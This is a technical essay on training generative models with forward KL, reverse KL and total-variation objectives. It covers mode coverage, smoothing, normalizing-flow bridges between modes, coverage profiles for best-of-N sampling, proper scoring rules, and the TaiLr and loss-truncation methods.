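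Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) shows the same behaviour in two dimensions. The forward KL fit stretches over both clusters, while the two reverse KL fits are local optima, each on a different cluster. Graduate Descent's *Interactive KL Divergence Fitting* lets readers move the clusters and restart the fit. The forward KL fit always ends at the moment-matching curve, but the reverse KL fit can end at a different curve after each restart.

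Minka treats both directions of KL as α-divergences, with forward KL at α = 1 and reverse KL at α = 0. Inclusive divergences (α of 1 or more) require q to be positive wherever p is, while exclusive ones (α below 1) allow q to be zero where p is positive. Under an exclusive divergence, leaving out an outcome x adds p(x)/(1 − α) to the divergence. This penalty is p(x) for reverse KL and 2p(x) at α = ½, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. Minka fits one Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow component and a short, wide one. As α increases, the fit changes smoothly from covering one component to covering both, and it changes most around α = ½. At large negative α, the Gaussian fits the component with the most probability, which need not be the one with the highest peak.

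TV, unlike either direction of KL, charges little for both errors, which explains its near-tie between the two fits to the equal clusters.

The same effects appear without bell curves. Minka's other example has two yes-or-no variables that always agree. Both are yes 75% of the time and both are no 25% of the time, but the model must treat them as independent. Minimising forward KL gives each variable a 75% probability of yes, so 37.5% of the model's pairs disagree, which never happens in the data. Minimising reverse KL gives a model that always produces "yes, yes", and a model that always produces "no, no" is a second local minimum. The TV is 0.375 for the forward KL model and 0.25 for the "yes, yes" model. It is slightly lower, at 0.232, for a model that gives each variable an 86.6% probability of yes, even though 23% of that model's pairs disagree.

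### Fits to overlapping clusters

The clusters so far have had equal widths and, in the main examples, have been well apart. In *f-GAN*, a paper on adversarial training with any f-divergence, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) fitted one Gaussian to a messier target. A narrow cluster at −1, with standard deviation 0.25, holds a third of the probability, and a wide cluster at 2, with standard deviation 1.41, holds the rest. They used numerical integration to find the best fit for each of five divergences.

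| Divergence | Mean of fit | Standard deviation of fit | Divergence at best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ² | 0.57 | 1.93 | 0.646 |
| Forward KL | 1.01 | 1.83 | 0.283 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.31 | 1.75 | 0.128 |
| Jeffrey | 1.32 | 1.70 | 0.571 |
| Reverse KL | 1.58 | 1.63 | 0.248 |

Minimising forward KL should match the target's mean and standard deviation, which are 1.01 and 1.83, so the forward KL row serves as a check. Pearson χ² uses f(t) = (t − 1)², which grows even faster than t log t when the model makes an outcome too rare. Its fit is the widest and the closest to the narrow cluster. Jeffrey's divergence is the sum of forward and reverse KL, while Jensen-Shannon averages the KL divergences from p and from q to their midpoint. Both give fits between those of forward and reverse KL.

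The reverse KL fit is shifted towards the wide cluster but does not match it. Its mean is 1.58 rather than 2, and it is wider than the cluster. The clusters overlap so much that there is no empty gap between them to avoid, so "mode-seeking" here describes a shift of only about half a unit.

Nowozin and colleagues also used samples to train one model on each of the five divergences, then scored every model on all five. On forward KL, the model trained on forward KL scored 0.281 and the model trained on reverse KL scored 0.352. On reverse KL, they scored 0.342 and 0.241 respectively. Each model did best on the divergence it was trained on, so comparing the models on only one divergence would have favoured the model trained on it.

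Comparing the fits on a separate task avoids that problem. Minka drew random mixtures of two Gaussians, fitted a single Gaussian to each for a range of α, and measured the error in the probability that x is above zero. The task stands in for a classifier choosing between two labels. The average error was lowest at α = 1, which is forward KL. Exclusive divergences did worse because their fits tended to put all the probability on one side of zero.

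But Minka recommends an exclusive divergence when the model is a poor match for the target, as when the target has many mirror-image modes and minimising forward KL would needlessly push the fit to cover them all. The choice depends on what the fit is for. A broad curve can get the probability of a large region about right even though most of its samples are unlike the data. Someone who needs one plausible sample is better off with a curve on a single cluster.

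### Adding a second bell curve

The conflict disappears if the model is a mixture of two bell curves, because it can then equal p. Nowozin and colleagues make the same point about image generators that are flexible enough to match their data.

*Gaussian Approximations for Probability Measures on R^d* (2016) proves a related result for targets whose modes get narrower. A single Gaussian can match the shape of one mode perfectly in the limit, but the divergence doesn't go to zero because the Gaussian leaves out the other modes. If the target has n modes, a mixture of n Gaussians fits it perfectly in the limit.

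The second curve also has to be in the right place. Suppose the model for the 90/10 mixture is 99% N(0, 1) and 1% N(0, 100). Its second component is a very wide curve centred on the large cluster, so neither component fits the small cluster, and its TV is 0.098, hardly better than before. Yet its forward KL is only 0.37 nats, less than half that of the moment-matching curve, because a little probability around x = 10 is enough to avoid very large log losses there.

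If the second component sits on the small cluster, only its weight is left to learn. The three measures then depend on that weight almost exactly as they did for the diagram method, because the clusters barely overlap.

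## Training on KL by maximum likelihood

The bell-curve fits relied on an exact formula for p. Engineers who train a model on photographs or text have only a finite set of examples. They can still minimise forward KL, because they can estimate the part that depends on the model from those examples.

### From examples to a gradient

Each training step draws a batch of examples, averages the log loss −log q(x) over the batch, and shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Since the examples come from p, the batch average is an unbiased estimate of the expected log loss under p, which is the only part of forward KL that affects the gradient.

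Reverse KL and TV are harder to minimise using only examples from p. Reverse KL needs log p(x) at outcomes that the model draws. The slope of TV depends on whether q(x) is above or below p(x), and we can't tell which from an example drawn from p. Huszár's *How to Train your Generative Models?* recommends reverse KL in principle for models whose samples people will look at, but adds that it is even harder to optimise from a finite sample than the likelihood.

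Single examples also preserve the strong pull on a lost mode. In the algebra-and-diagram example, the model gives diagrams a probability of δ instead of 10%. With a learning rate of 1, a diagram solution in the data raises the logit for diagrams by 1 − δ, and an algebra solution lowers it by δ. The average change is

0.1(1 − δ) − 0.9δ = 0.1 − δ

which is the same as when training compares q with the whole of p. At δ = 0.001, nine examples in ten hardly move the logit, and the tenth moves it by almost a full unit.

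A language model calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log loss of the answer is the sum of the log losses of its tokens. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30, or about 4.61 nats. This is useful in training because each token adds its own term to the gradient, and an unlikely token elsewhere in the answer doesn't weaken that term.

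An engineer can't judge how close q is to p from the log loss alone, because the loss also includes the entropy of p. In the valley, the forecaster's average log loss is 1.060 nats, of which 0.943 nats is the entropy of the weather and only 0.117 is KL. Someone who has only the weather records can measure the total but can't split it exactly. Chen and colleagues note that distillation is an exception, because the teacher model's probabilities are available.

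### Outcomes missing from the data

If the model lets each outcome's probability vary freely, maximum likelihood sets it to that outcome's share of the sample. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, explains why these shares are a poor estimate when the error is measured in KL. They assign zero probability to any outcome absent from the sample, and a single such outcome makes KL infinite.

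The classical repair is to add one to every count before calculating the shares. With n observations and d possible outcomes, each outcome gets the probability

(count + 1)/(n + d)

Laplace proposed this rule for two outcomes. It follows from assuming that all possible distributions are equally plausible before any data arrive. A later variant by Krichevsky and Trofimov adds one half instead of one.

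Suppose a newcomer to the valley records 20 days and sees no mild ones, which happens about 12% of the time.

| | p | Days recorded | Raw share | Add one | Add one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.50 | 12 | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.581 |
| Mild | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Warm | 0.40 | 8 | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.395 |
| Forward KL (nats) | | | infinite | 0.031 | 0.075 |
| TV | | | 0.100 | 0.065 | 0.081 |

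Adding one brings KL down from infinity to 0.031 nats, while TV falls only from 0.100 to 0.065. The adjustment does some harm if the record is already right, but the harm is small compared with the infinite loss it guards against. If the 20 days had split into 10 cold, 2 mild and 8 warm, the raw shares would match p exactly, and adding one would raise KL from zero to 0.004 nats.

The insurance works for every possible p. Mourtada quotes a bound on the expected KL of the add-one rule:

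log(1 + (d − 1)/(n + 1))

For three outcomes and 20 days, this is 0.091 nats. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) reports that the rule's expected KL is within a factor of two of the best achievable rate.

The add-one rule works poorly when there are far more possible outcomes than observations. After 1,000 observations from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at least 99,000 tokens haven't appeared, and the rule gives them at least 98% of the probability in total. Mourtada therefore studies rules that adjust the amount of smoothing to the data.

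Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample its missing mass. For long sentences, the missing mass of any training corpus is close to 1. A softmax keeps every probability above zero, but if each outcome had its own logit, every training step would lower the logits of the absent outcomes, and their probabilities would drift towards the zero that raw counts give them. Neural networks do better because they use the same parameters for many contexts, so training on one sentence can also raise the probability of similar sentences that are not in the corpus.

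### One bad example

A model trained by maximum likelihood has to cover everything in the data, including the mistakes. Suppose 99 measurements follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a typing error turns the hundredth into 100. The maximum-likelihood bell curve then has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, which is ten times too wide.

Maximum likelihood favours the wide curve because it greatly reduces the typo's log loss. Under the correct curve, N(0, 1), the log loss averages 1.4 nats for good measurements and is about 5,000 nats for the typo. The wide curve raises the average for good measurements to 3.2 nats but lowers the typo's loss to 52. Ignoring the typo would add only 0.01 to TV, so objectives based on TV can fit the good measurements without widening the curve.

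A softmax model is less fragile, because a single example can't change any logit by more than the learning rate. But the example's effect on the logits doesn't shrink as the example becomes less plausible. A wrong token to which the model gives a probability of one in a million has a log loss of 13.8 nats, as much as 20 tokens with a probability of one half. If a few examples have very large losses, they are therefore worth inspecting by hand, since they may be errors or belong to a mode that the model has dropped.

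### Bridges between modes

Models trained by maximum likelihood can also place probability in the gap between two modes. An example comes from lattice QCD, which simulates quarks and gluons on a grid of points in space and time. Kaiser, Karsch and colleagues (2026), in *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data*, trained generative models on simulations of a theory with five types of quark of equal mass. When the quarks are light, the theory changes abruptly between two phases, as water does when it boils. Near the transition both phases occur, so the distribution of a quantity called the chiral condensate has two peaks. Above a critical quark mass, the change is gradual.

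The researchers locate the critical mass using the kurtosis of the condensate, which is the average fourth power of its distance from the mean, divided by the square of its variance. In very large volumes, the kurtosis is 1 for an abrupt transition, 3 for a gradual one, and about 1.60 at the critical point.

Even a small amount of probability misplaced between the two modes distorts the kurtosis. Two equal spikes at −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. If a model moves a share η of the probability to the midpoint, the variance and the average fourth power both fall to 1 − η, so the kurtosis rises to 1/(1 − η). At η = 5%, the kurtosis is about 1.05, which makes an abrupt transition look slightly more gradual than it is.

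Kaiser and colleagues found an error in this direction. When trained on all the available simulation data, their models put unphysical probability between the two phases, which made estimates of the critical mass systematically too low. The models also put probability between two well-separated Gaussians when trained on artificial data, where the team knew the right answer. Longer training didn't remove the bias, but a larger model reduced it.

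The improvement with size suggests that the divergence is only part of the cause. Kaiser and colleagues used a normalising flow, a model that turns simple random noise into data through an invertible function. If the noise has a single mode, the function must pull that mode apart to make two. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) states that a flow has to leave some probability in the empty space when its noise has fewer separate modes than the target. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes this leftover probability as a filament of density connecting the modes.

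The gap between two Gaussian clusters isn't strictly empty, since a Gaussian's density is positive everywhere. But *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) points out that the flow must still stretch a thin slice of noise over the whole gap, and a flow's depth limits how much it can stretch that slice.

To fit the equal clusters at −4 and 4 perfectly, the function must have a slope of e⁸, or about 3,000, at the midpoint, because the density of p there is e⁻⁸ times the peak density of the noise. For clusters at −10 and 10, the slope must be about 5 × 10²¹. If the slope can't exceed 100, the flow puts at least 0.8% of its probability between −1 and 1, where p has 0.13%.

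A bridge of this size can add less than 0.01 nats to the forward KL, so removing it would barely lower the log loss. A different objective could penalise the bridge more heavily, but the architecture would still limit how steep the flow can be.

### Wells that the sampler never reached

In some physical problems, the energy of each configuration is known, which gives p up to a constant factor. One can then remove bridges after training by weighting each of the model's samples by p/q. This makes samples from a bridge count for almost nothing, but it cannot recover a mode that the model never samples.

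Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, show how training on forward KL can lose such a mode. A Boltzmann generator is a flow that learns to sample the likely configurations of a physical system, which cluster in low-energy regions called wells. These experiments had no initial dataset, so a separate sampling procedure generated the training points, starting from the flow's own output. If neither the flow nor the sampler reached a well, the training set contained nothing from it, and the measured log loss included no penalty for leaving it out.

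One test used a two-dimensional energy surface with four wells. The flow trained on forward KL found two of them, and only 51.6% of a set of reference configurations had a sample from the flow nearby. Yet the flow's effective sample size, a common quality score, was 0.978 out of 1.

This score depends on how much the ratio p/q varies across the model's own samples. A flow that fits half of p perfectly and misses the rest has a ratio of ½ at every sample, so its score is 1. Feng and colleagues call this a "fake ESS".

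The failure was worse in a lattice model with two wells, the smaller of which holds about 12.6% of the probability. Each of the six flows trained on forward KL covered only one well. One covered the smaller well, so it missed about 87% of the target, and its effective sample size was 0.854.

The researchers also trained flows on a harsher divergence, which averages p/q itself over the data instead of its logarithm and so penalises a nearly dropped mode far more. This helped only sometimes. In another test, the flows found a third well that forward KL had missed, but in the four-well test they stopped at the same two wells, and they collapsed in all six lattice runs. The researchers left out a memory of past samples that the original method uses, so the original might do better.

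Feng and colleagues succeeded by searching for new wells. They scattered points with random noise, moved them downhill in energy, and then made small random moves around the minima they reached. They also added a loss term that compares p/q between pairs of points, including points from this search. The flows then found all four wells in the two-dimensional test and both wells in every lattice run. On the smaller lattice, the estimated weight of the minor well was 12.7 to 12.8%.

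The search relied on an energy function that can be evaluated anywhere, even where there is no training data. Someone training on a fixed collection of texts has no such function, and can recover a missing mode only by collecting more data or if the model generalises to it from related examples.

### What a low KL guarantees

Even if the data contain every mode and training reaches a low KL, the model may still make part of p at least N times too rare. The coverage profile, Cov_N, is the probability of that part under p.

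Chen and colleagues' bound on this share has a short proof. Write t for the ratio p(x)/q(x) and use the form of forward KL in which no term is negative:

KL(p‖q) = Σ q(x)(t log t − t + 1) = Σ p(x)(log t − 1 + 1/t)

The expression in the last brackets increases with t once t is above 1. Every outcome with t ≥ N therefore adds at least p(x)(log N − 1 + 1/N), and the other outcomes add zero or more. Summing over the neglected outcomes gives

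KL(p‖q) ≥ Cov_N × (log N − 1 + 1/N)

Dropping the 1/N and writing log N − 1 as log(N/e) gives the bound for N above e:

Cov_N ≤ KL(p‖q)/log(N/e)

The same approach works for TV, which is the sum of p(x) − q(x) over the outcomes that the model makes too rare. An outcome with t ≥ N has q(x) ≤ p(x)/N, so it adds at least p(x)(1 − 1/N). It follows that

Cov_N ≤ TV/(1 − 1/N)

This bound barely changes as N grows, and no better one is possible. If a model drops a mode of weight 0.1 and scales up the rest, TV is 0.1 and so is Cov_N for every large N.

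| N | Largest Cov_N if KL = 0.1 nats | Largest Cov_N if TV = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 10¹² | 0.004 | 0.100 |

A KL of 0.1 nats and a TV of 0.1 don't indicate equally good fits, so the columns are best compared by how they change with N. Under KL, the share of the data that can be N times too rare shrinks as N grows, but only logarithmically, so squaring N roughly halves it. Under TV, that share stays at 10% whether the data is ten thousand or a trillion times too rare.

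### Why rare answers are worth keeping

The difference between rare and absent matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a program samples N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. The model needs to produce a correct answer only once if a checker can recognise it. Suppose only a diagram will solve a problem. A model that draws a diagram once in a thousand answers has a 63% chance of solving it in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. If it draws one once in a million answers, its chance in 1,000 attempts is 0.1%.

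Chen and colleagues prove that a small coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of success. They measure how far best-of-N sampling from q falls short of a single answer from p. If Cov_M is at most ½, a few times M attempts reduce this shortfall to little more than Cov_M.

Conversely, for any model and any N, there is a task on which N attempts by the model fall short of p's success probability by at least half of Cov_{2N}. The task is to produce one of the answers that the model makes at least 2N times too rare. Each attempt succeeds with at most 1/(2N) of p's probability, so N attempts together succeed with at most half of that probability.

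Together with the bound on Cov_N, this gives an estimate of the number of attempts needed. With a KL of 0.1 nats, N has to be about 60,000 to guarantee that the neglected share is at most 1%. A TV of 0.1 alone cannot guarantee a neglected share below 10%, however many attempts are made.

The estimate becomes useless for long answers because KL adds up over tokens. At 5 nats per answer, the bound puts the number of attempts needed to get the neglected share below 10% at about 10²², but the true number can be far smaller. The model that picks a nonsensical token 1% of the time reaches 5 nats over 500 tokens, but it makes every genuine answer only about 152 times too rare, so Cov_N is zero for any N above that.

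### Coverage can be good when KL is infinite

Chen and colleagues explain that maximum likelihood often does better than its KL suggests because an outcome missing from the sample is usually too rare to matter much, while a more common one appears often enough for the model to learn it. Their simplest case is the rare "yes", which has a probability of 0.1%. About 37% of datasets with 1,000 examples contain no "yes". KL is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 for every large N because the model neglects nothing else. With 20,000 examples, about 99% of datasets contain more than ten instances of "yes", and the fitted model then gives it more than half its true probability.

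Their main theorem extends this reasoning to other models trained by maximum likelihood. If one of the models under consideration equals p and N is at least 8, then with high probability Cov_N is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the complexity of the set of models divided by n log N, where n is the number of examples, so it shrinks as N grows. The second accounts for missing mass. It also shrinks as n grows, but it uses a much cruder measure of complexity that ignores all but very large differences between models. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the answers.

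The proof relies on how steep the logarithm is. Suppose a model gives 2% of the data a probability at least a million times lower than p does. About 2% of the training examples then have a log loss at least 13.8 nats higher under the model than under p, which adds about 0.28 nats to the model's average loss. The model can offset this only by giving the remaining examples more probability than p does. Because probabilities sum to one, that can lower the average loss by at most about 0.02 nats. With enough data, p would therefore have the higher likelihood, and maximum likelihood wouldn't select this model.

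The results of an experiment on finding paths through graphs are consistent with the theorem. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture in which 94% of the graphs were easy and the rest were too hard to learn from the data provided. They tested paths with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate steps. After training, KL grew in proportion to the length of the path, while the coverage profile was about the same at all three lengths.

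The theorem applies to the model with the highest likelihood, which gradient descent may not reach. For a simplified language model, the researchers prove that plain gradient descent can need more data as answers get longer. Some prompts produce gradients that grow with answer length, and these require a learning rate that is too low for other prompts. Rescaling the gradient at each step removes this dependence on length.

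### When a lower KL means worse coverage

The theorem's other assumption, that some available model equals p, is harder to satisfy. Without it, maximum likelihood can select the model with worse coverage.

Suppose each prompt asks for the result of a fair coin toss. Model A gives heads a probability of 30% on every prompt. Model B is exact on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives heads a millionth of its true probability. Forward KL is 0.087 nats for A and 0.066 for B, so with enough data maximum likelihood selects B. But B almost never produces heads on that 1% of prompts, whereas A always gives both outcomes more than half their true probability. Chen and colleagues prove their negative result with a pair of models much like these.

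The problem also appeared during training. In another version of the graph task, each graph had four valid paths, but the training data used only one of them. For 90% of the graphs, a rule based on odd and even numbers determined which path was used, and for the other 10%, the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but only through a calculation too difficult for the model to learn.

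A simplified version shows what can happen. Since the model can't tell which rule applies, let it follow the common rule with probability a and the opposite rule with probability 1 − a on every graph. Its forward KL is

−0.9 log a − 0.1 log(1 − a)

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov₅ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Success with 1 attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success with 5 attempts | 97% | 94% |

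Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 halves KL and makes the first attempt much more likely to succeed. But the right path for the less common graphs now has a tenth of the probability it should have, instead of half, so the model succeeds within five attempts less often than before.

In the actual experiment, KL fell throughout training. The coverage profile improved at first, while the model was learning both kinds of graph, then got worse in the second half as the model lost coverage of the less common kind. For large N, the coverage profile predicted success with N attempts better than KL did.

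The usual practice of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest log loss was therefore a poor choice for best-of-N sampling. Chen and colleagues got a better model by comparing checkpoints in pairs. For each checkpoint, they measured how often each of the others gave a held-out answer at least N times more probability. They took the highest of these rates and kept the checkpoint for which it was lowest.

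## Training on total variation

Much of the appeal of total variation (TV) as a training objective is that a model trained on it could be unaffected by the typing error that ruins a maximum-likelihood fit. But the gradient of TV depends on p(x), the probability of x under the data distribution, which the training examples don't include.

Ji and colleagues show that, for an example x from the data, the correct gradient step on TV raises q(x) at a rate proportional to 1/p(x) if q(x) is less than p(x), and does nothing otherwise.

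Counting past days gives a good estimate of p(x) in the valley, but counting fails for sentences because almost every sentence in a corpus occurs only once. A classifier trained to distinguish data from the model's samples can estimate p/q, as in adversarial training, but its errors would bias the objective.

### Linear loss

The simplest substitute is to pretend that p puts all its probability on the observed outcome x. That distribution overlaps with q by q(x), so the TV between them is 1 − q(x), which is called linear loss. It never exceeds 1, so a single odd example can't dominate the average as it can with log loss.

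Suppose 60% of the solutions to a maths problem use algebra and 40% use a diagram. If the model gives algebra a probability of a, the average linear loss is

0.6(1 − a) + 0.4a = 0.6 − 0.2a

This falls in a straight line as a increases, so the minimum is at a = 1, where the model never draws a diagram.

| Model (algebra, diagram) | TV | Average linear loss | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
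| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.673 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.778 |
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite |

TV and log loss are lowest for the correct model, (0.6, 0.4), while linear loss is lowest for the model with the highest TV in the table. More data wouldn't help, since the calculation already uses the exact p. With any number of outcomes, the average linear loss is 1 − Σ p(x)q(x), and putting all the probability on the most common outcome minimises it.

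The error arises because the average TV between the single-outcome distributions and q is not the TV between p and q, even though those distributions average to p. The gap between these two values depends on q. In the table, it shrinks from 0.48 for the correct model to zero for the model that dropped the diagram mode. The same substitution is harmless for KL because the gap is the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on q.

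### Proper scoring rules

Linear loss is not what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule scores a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting anything other than the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it. The logarithmic score, which is log loss with the sign reversed, is strictly proper.

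Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the linear score is not proper. It encourages forecasters to exaggerate the peaks of the distributions they believe. If a forecaster believes that a quantity follows N(0, 1), reporting that distribution scores 0.28 on average. Reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.38, even though the forecaster expects 62% of outcomes to fall outside that range.

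Log loss and linear loss are both local: they use only the probability of the observed outcome. With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is essentially the only local scoring rule that is also proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the dominance of log loss in language modelling to this property, since a non-local rule would need the probabilities of all possible sentences.

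Even a non-local loss can't rank forecasts by TV. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1985 result by Nau that implies no proper scoring rule ranks forecasts by their summed absolute difference from the truth, which is twice TV. An example with three outcomes shows why. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and model B gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the third outcome makes up at least 70% of the data, A and B have the same TV, however the rest is divided between the first two outcomes.

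A loss that ranked models by TV would have to give A and B the same average on all such data. If the data contain only the third outcome, A and B must have equal losses on that outcome. Adding some of the first outcome then forces their losses on it to be equal too, and the same goes for the second. A and B would therefore have equal losses on every outcome, so the loss couldn't rank A above B even when the data match A exactly.

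With only two outcomes, minimising the average Brier score also minimises TV. The Brier score, another strictly proper rule, penalises the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Its average exceeds the lowest possible value by Σ(p(x) − q(x))², which equals 2TV² when there are two outcomes.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove in *Information Measures* that KL is, up to a constant factor, the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence. A Bregman divergence is the excess loss of a smooth proper scoring rule. Training on any other f-divergence therefore requires either an approximation or information about p besides single examples.

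### TaiLr: a compromise between the two losses

Ji and colleagues approximated TV in three steps to get TaiLr (pronounced "tailor"), a loss that can be used to train a text generator.

The first step replaces the TV between whole texts with a sum over tokens. Each term is the TV between the data's and the model's distributions of the next token, at one position in a text from the data. Averaged over the data, this sum is never less than the TV between whole texts, but it can be much more. If a model picks a nonsensical token 1% of the time, the sum over 500 tokens is 5, although TV can't exceed 1. Still, a sum of zero guarantees a TV of zero.

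The second step replaces the unknown distribution of the next token with the token that actually occurred, which gives linear loss. Ji and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that the average linear loss is an upper bound on TV. The bound is correct, but they conclude that minimising it also minimises TV, which doesn't follow. In the 60/40 problem, the bound is 0.48 when the model is correct and TV is zero, but it reaches its minimum of 0.40 when the model has dropped a mode.

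The paper describes the problem with this step as high variance when many tokens are plausible. But averaging over more examples doesn't reduce this kind of variance, because each example enters the loss separately.

The third step softens the substitution. In place of p, TaiLr uses a proxy distribution that gives a share γ to the observed token and the remaining 1 − γ to the model's own current distribution. The observed token then has a proxy probability of γ + (1 − γ)q. Putting this into the TV gradient in place of p gives the gradient of log loss multiplied by a weight:

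weight = q/(γ + (1 − γ)q)

Training treats the weight as a constant when it calculates the gradient. At γ = 0 the weight is 1, which leaves ordinary log loss. At γ = 1 the weight is q, which cancels the 1/q in the gradient of log loss and leaves linear loss. For values of γ in between, a token's weight is about 0.5 when its probability is close to γ. With γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.01.

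TaiLr isn't proper for any γ above zero. Its gradient is the same as that of the loss

−log(γ + (1 − γ)q)/(1 − γ)

which never exceeds −log γ/(1 − γ), or 2.6 nats at γ = 0.1, so abandoning an outcome has a limited cost. To find the model it favours, take the data with 90% algebra and 10% diagrams. The average loss is lowest when the adjusted probabilities γ + (1 − γ)q are in proportion to p. They add up to 1 + γ, so the diagram method gets

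q = (0.1(1 + γ) − γ)/(1 − γ)

or zero if this is negative.

| γ | Diagram share at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 9.999% |
| 0.01 | 9.2% |
| 0.05 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.12 and above | 0 |

More generally, the model that minimises the loss gives zero probability to any outcome less than γ times as likely as the most common one. Ji and colleagues also set a lower limit on the weight, to help the model early in training. When the weight would otherwise fall below that limit, the loss is a scaled-down log loss, so in practice a rare outcome can become very rare but not disappear.

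### What TaiLr achieved

Ji and colleagues first tested TaiLr in a setting where they knew p. They trained a small recurrent network on image captions, treated it as the true source, and generated 10,000 captions from it. They used these captions to train two new networks, one with log loss and the other with TaiLr. They then measured the perplexity of each new network's captions under the source, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token. Perplexity was 31.6 for the log-loss network's captions and 26.9 for the TaiLr network's, so the TaiLr captions were more typical of the source.

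TaiLr didn't achieve this by dropping large parts of the data. The TaiLr network's own perplexity on new captions from the source was 22.4, slightly better than the log-loss network's 22.6. With unlimited data, log loss would give the lower perplexity, so with only 10,000 captions TaiLr may have helped partly by reducing overfitting.

The researchers compared TaiLr with log loss and several other objectives on real text. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many short word sequences a text shares with a human reference, and Mauve measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing.

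| Task | Measure | Log loss | Loss truncation | TaiLr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English translation | BLEU | 34.27 | 34.48 | 35.05 |
| News headlines | ROUGE-L | 35.70 | 35.85 | 36.24 |
| Stories | Mauve | 56.42 | 45.35 | 64.64 |

The improvements are small for translation and headlines but large for stories. The best value of γ was about 0.1 for translation and about 0.00001 for stories, and results for stories quickly got worse as γ approached 1. At γ = 0.00001, a token with a probability of one in a thousand keeps 99% of its weight, so the best "total variation" objective for stories was log loss with less weight on extremely improbable tokens. Translation works with a larger γ because there are usually fewer plausible next tokens.

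Shao and colleagues later ran TaiLr in their own comparison, with mixed results. It raised BLEU from 27.61 to 27.95 for English-to-German translation and from 41.92 to 42.12 for English-to-French. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it did worse than log loss on all three ROUGE measures. Its score on ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, was 15.99, compared with 17.00 for log loss.

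### Loss truncation

Discarding the examples with the highest log loss is a simpler way to get some of TV's robustness. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, developed this method for data with many faulty references. They inspected 300 headlines from the Gigaword news collection and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model had to summarise. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3 nats, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 nats.

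Training begins with ordinary log loss on all the data, because an untrained model's losses are a poor guide to which examples are faulty. The program then keeps a running estimate of the cutoff for the fraction c of recent examples with the highest losses, and sets any loss above that cutoff to zero.

Kang and Hashimoto justify this with a version of Pinsker's inequality. If p_t is the data distribution after removing a share c, then

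TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t‖q) + 2c + c²

Unlike the ordinary inequality, this one remains useful when the model gives zero probability to a small part of the data. If the model drops 10% of the data and fits the rest perfectly, KL is infinite, TV is 0.1, and the new bound is 0.46. But for c above 0.41, the last two terms add up to more than 1, so the bound adds nothing to the fact that TV can't exceed 1. Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 in their main experiment, on headlines, so the bound puts no useful limit on that model's TV.

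HUSE, a score based on human ratings and model probabilities, estimates the overlap between a model's texts and human ones. Truncation raised it from 0.55 to 0.58. The quality component rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while the diversity component fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

A stricter version also rejected most of the headlines sampled from the model, keeping only those with the lowest log loss. Raters gave these an average of 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines, but the diversity component was only 0.12.

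Truncation removes rare correct answers along with mistakes, since both have a high loss. Suppose 90% of the solutions in the data use algebra and 10% use a diagram. If the model matches these proportions exactly, a diagram solution has a log loss of 2.30 nats and an algebra solution 0.11. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss then removes every diagram solution, and further training teaches the model to use only algebra.

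Something similar happened in Ji and colleagues' story experiment. Long stories have a high total loss simply because they have many tokens, so truncation discarded them and the model learned to write very short stories. This explains the low Mauve score in the table.

### From improper losses to Brier scores

The main experiments for loss truncation (2020) and TaiLr (2023) used models that are small by current standards. Linear loss has since returned in fine-tuning large language models, but other work kept losses whose minimum is at q = p.

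Shao and colleagues trained text generators on the Brier score and on the spherical score, which rewards a small angle between the predicted and true probabilities. They scored one token at a time to avoid needing sentence probabilities. The model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a non-local score is easy to calculate at each position.

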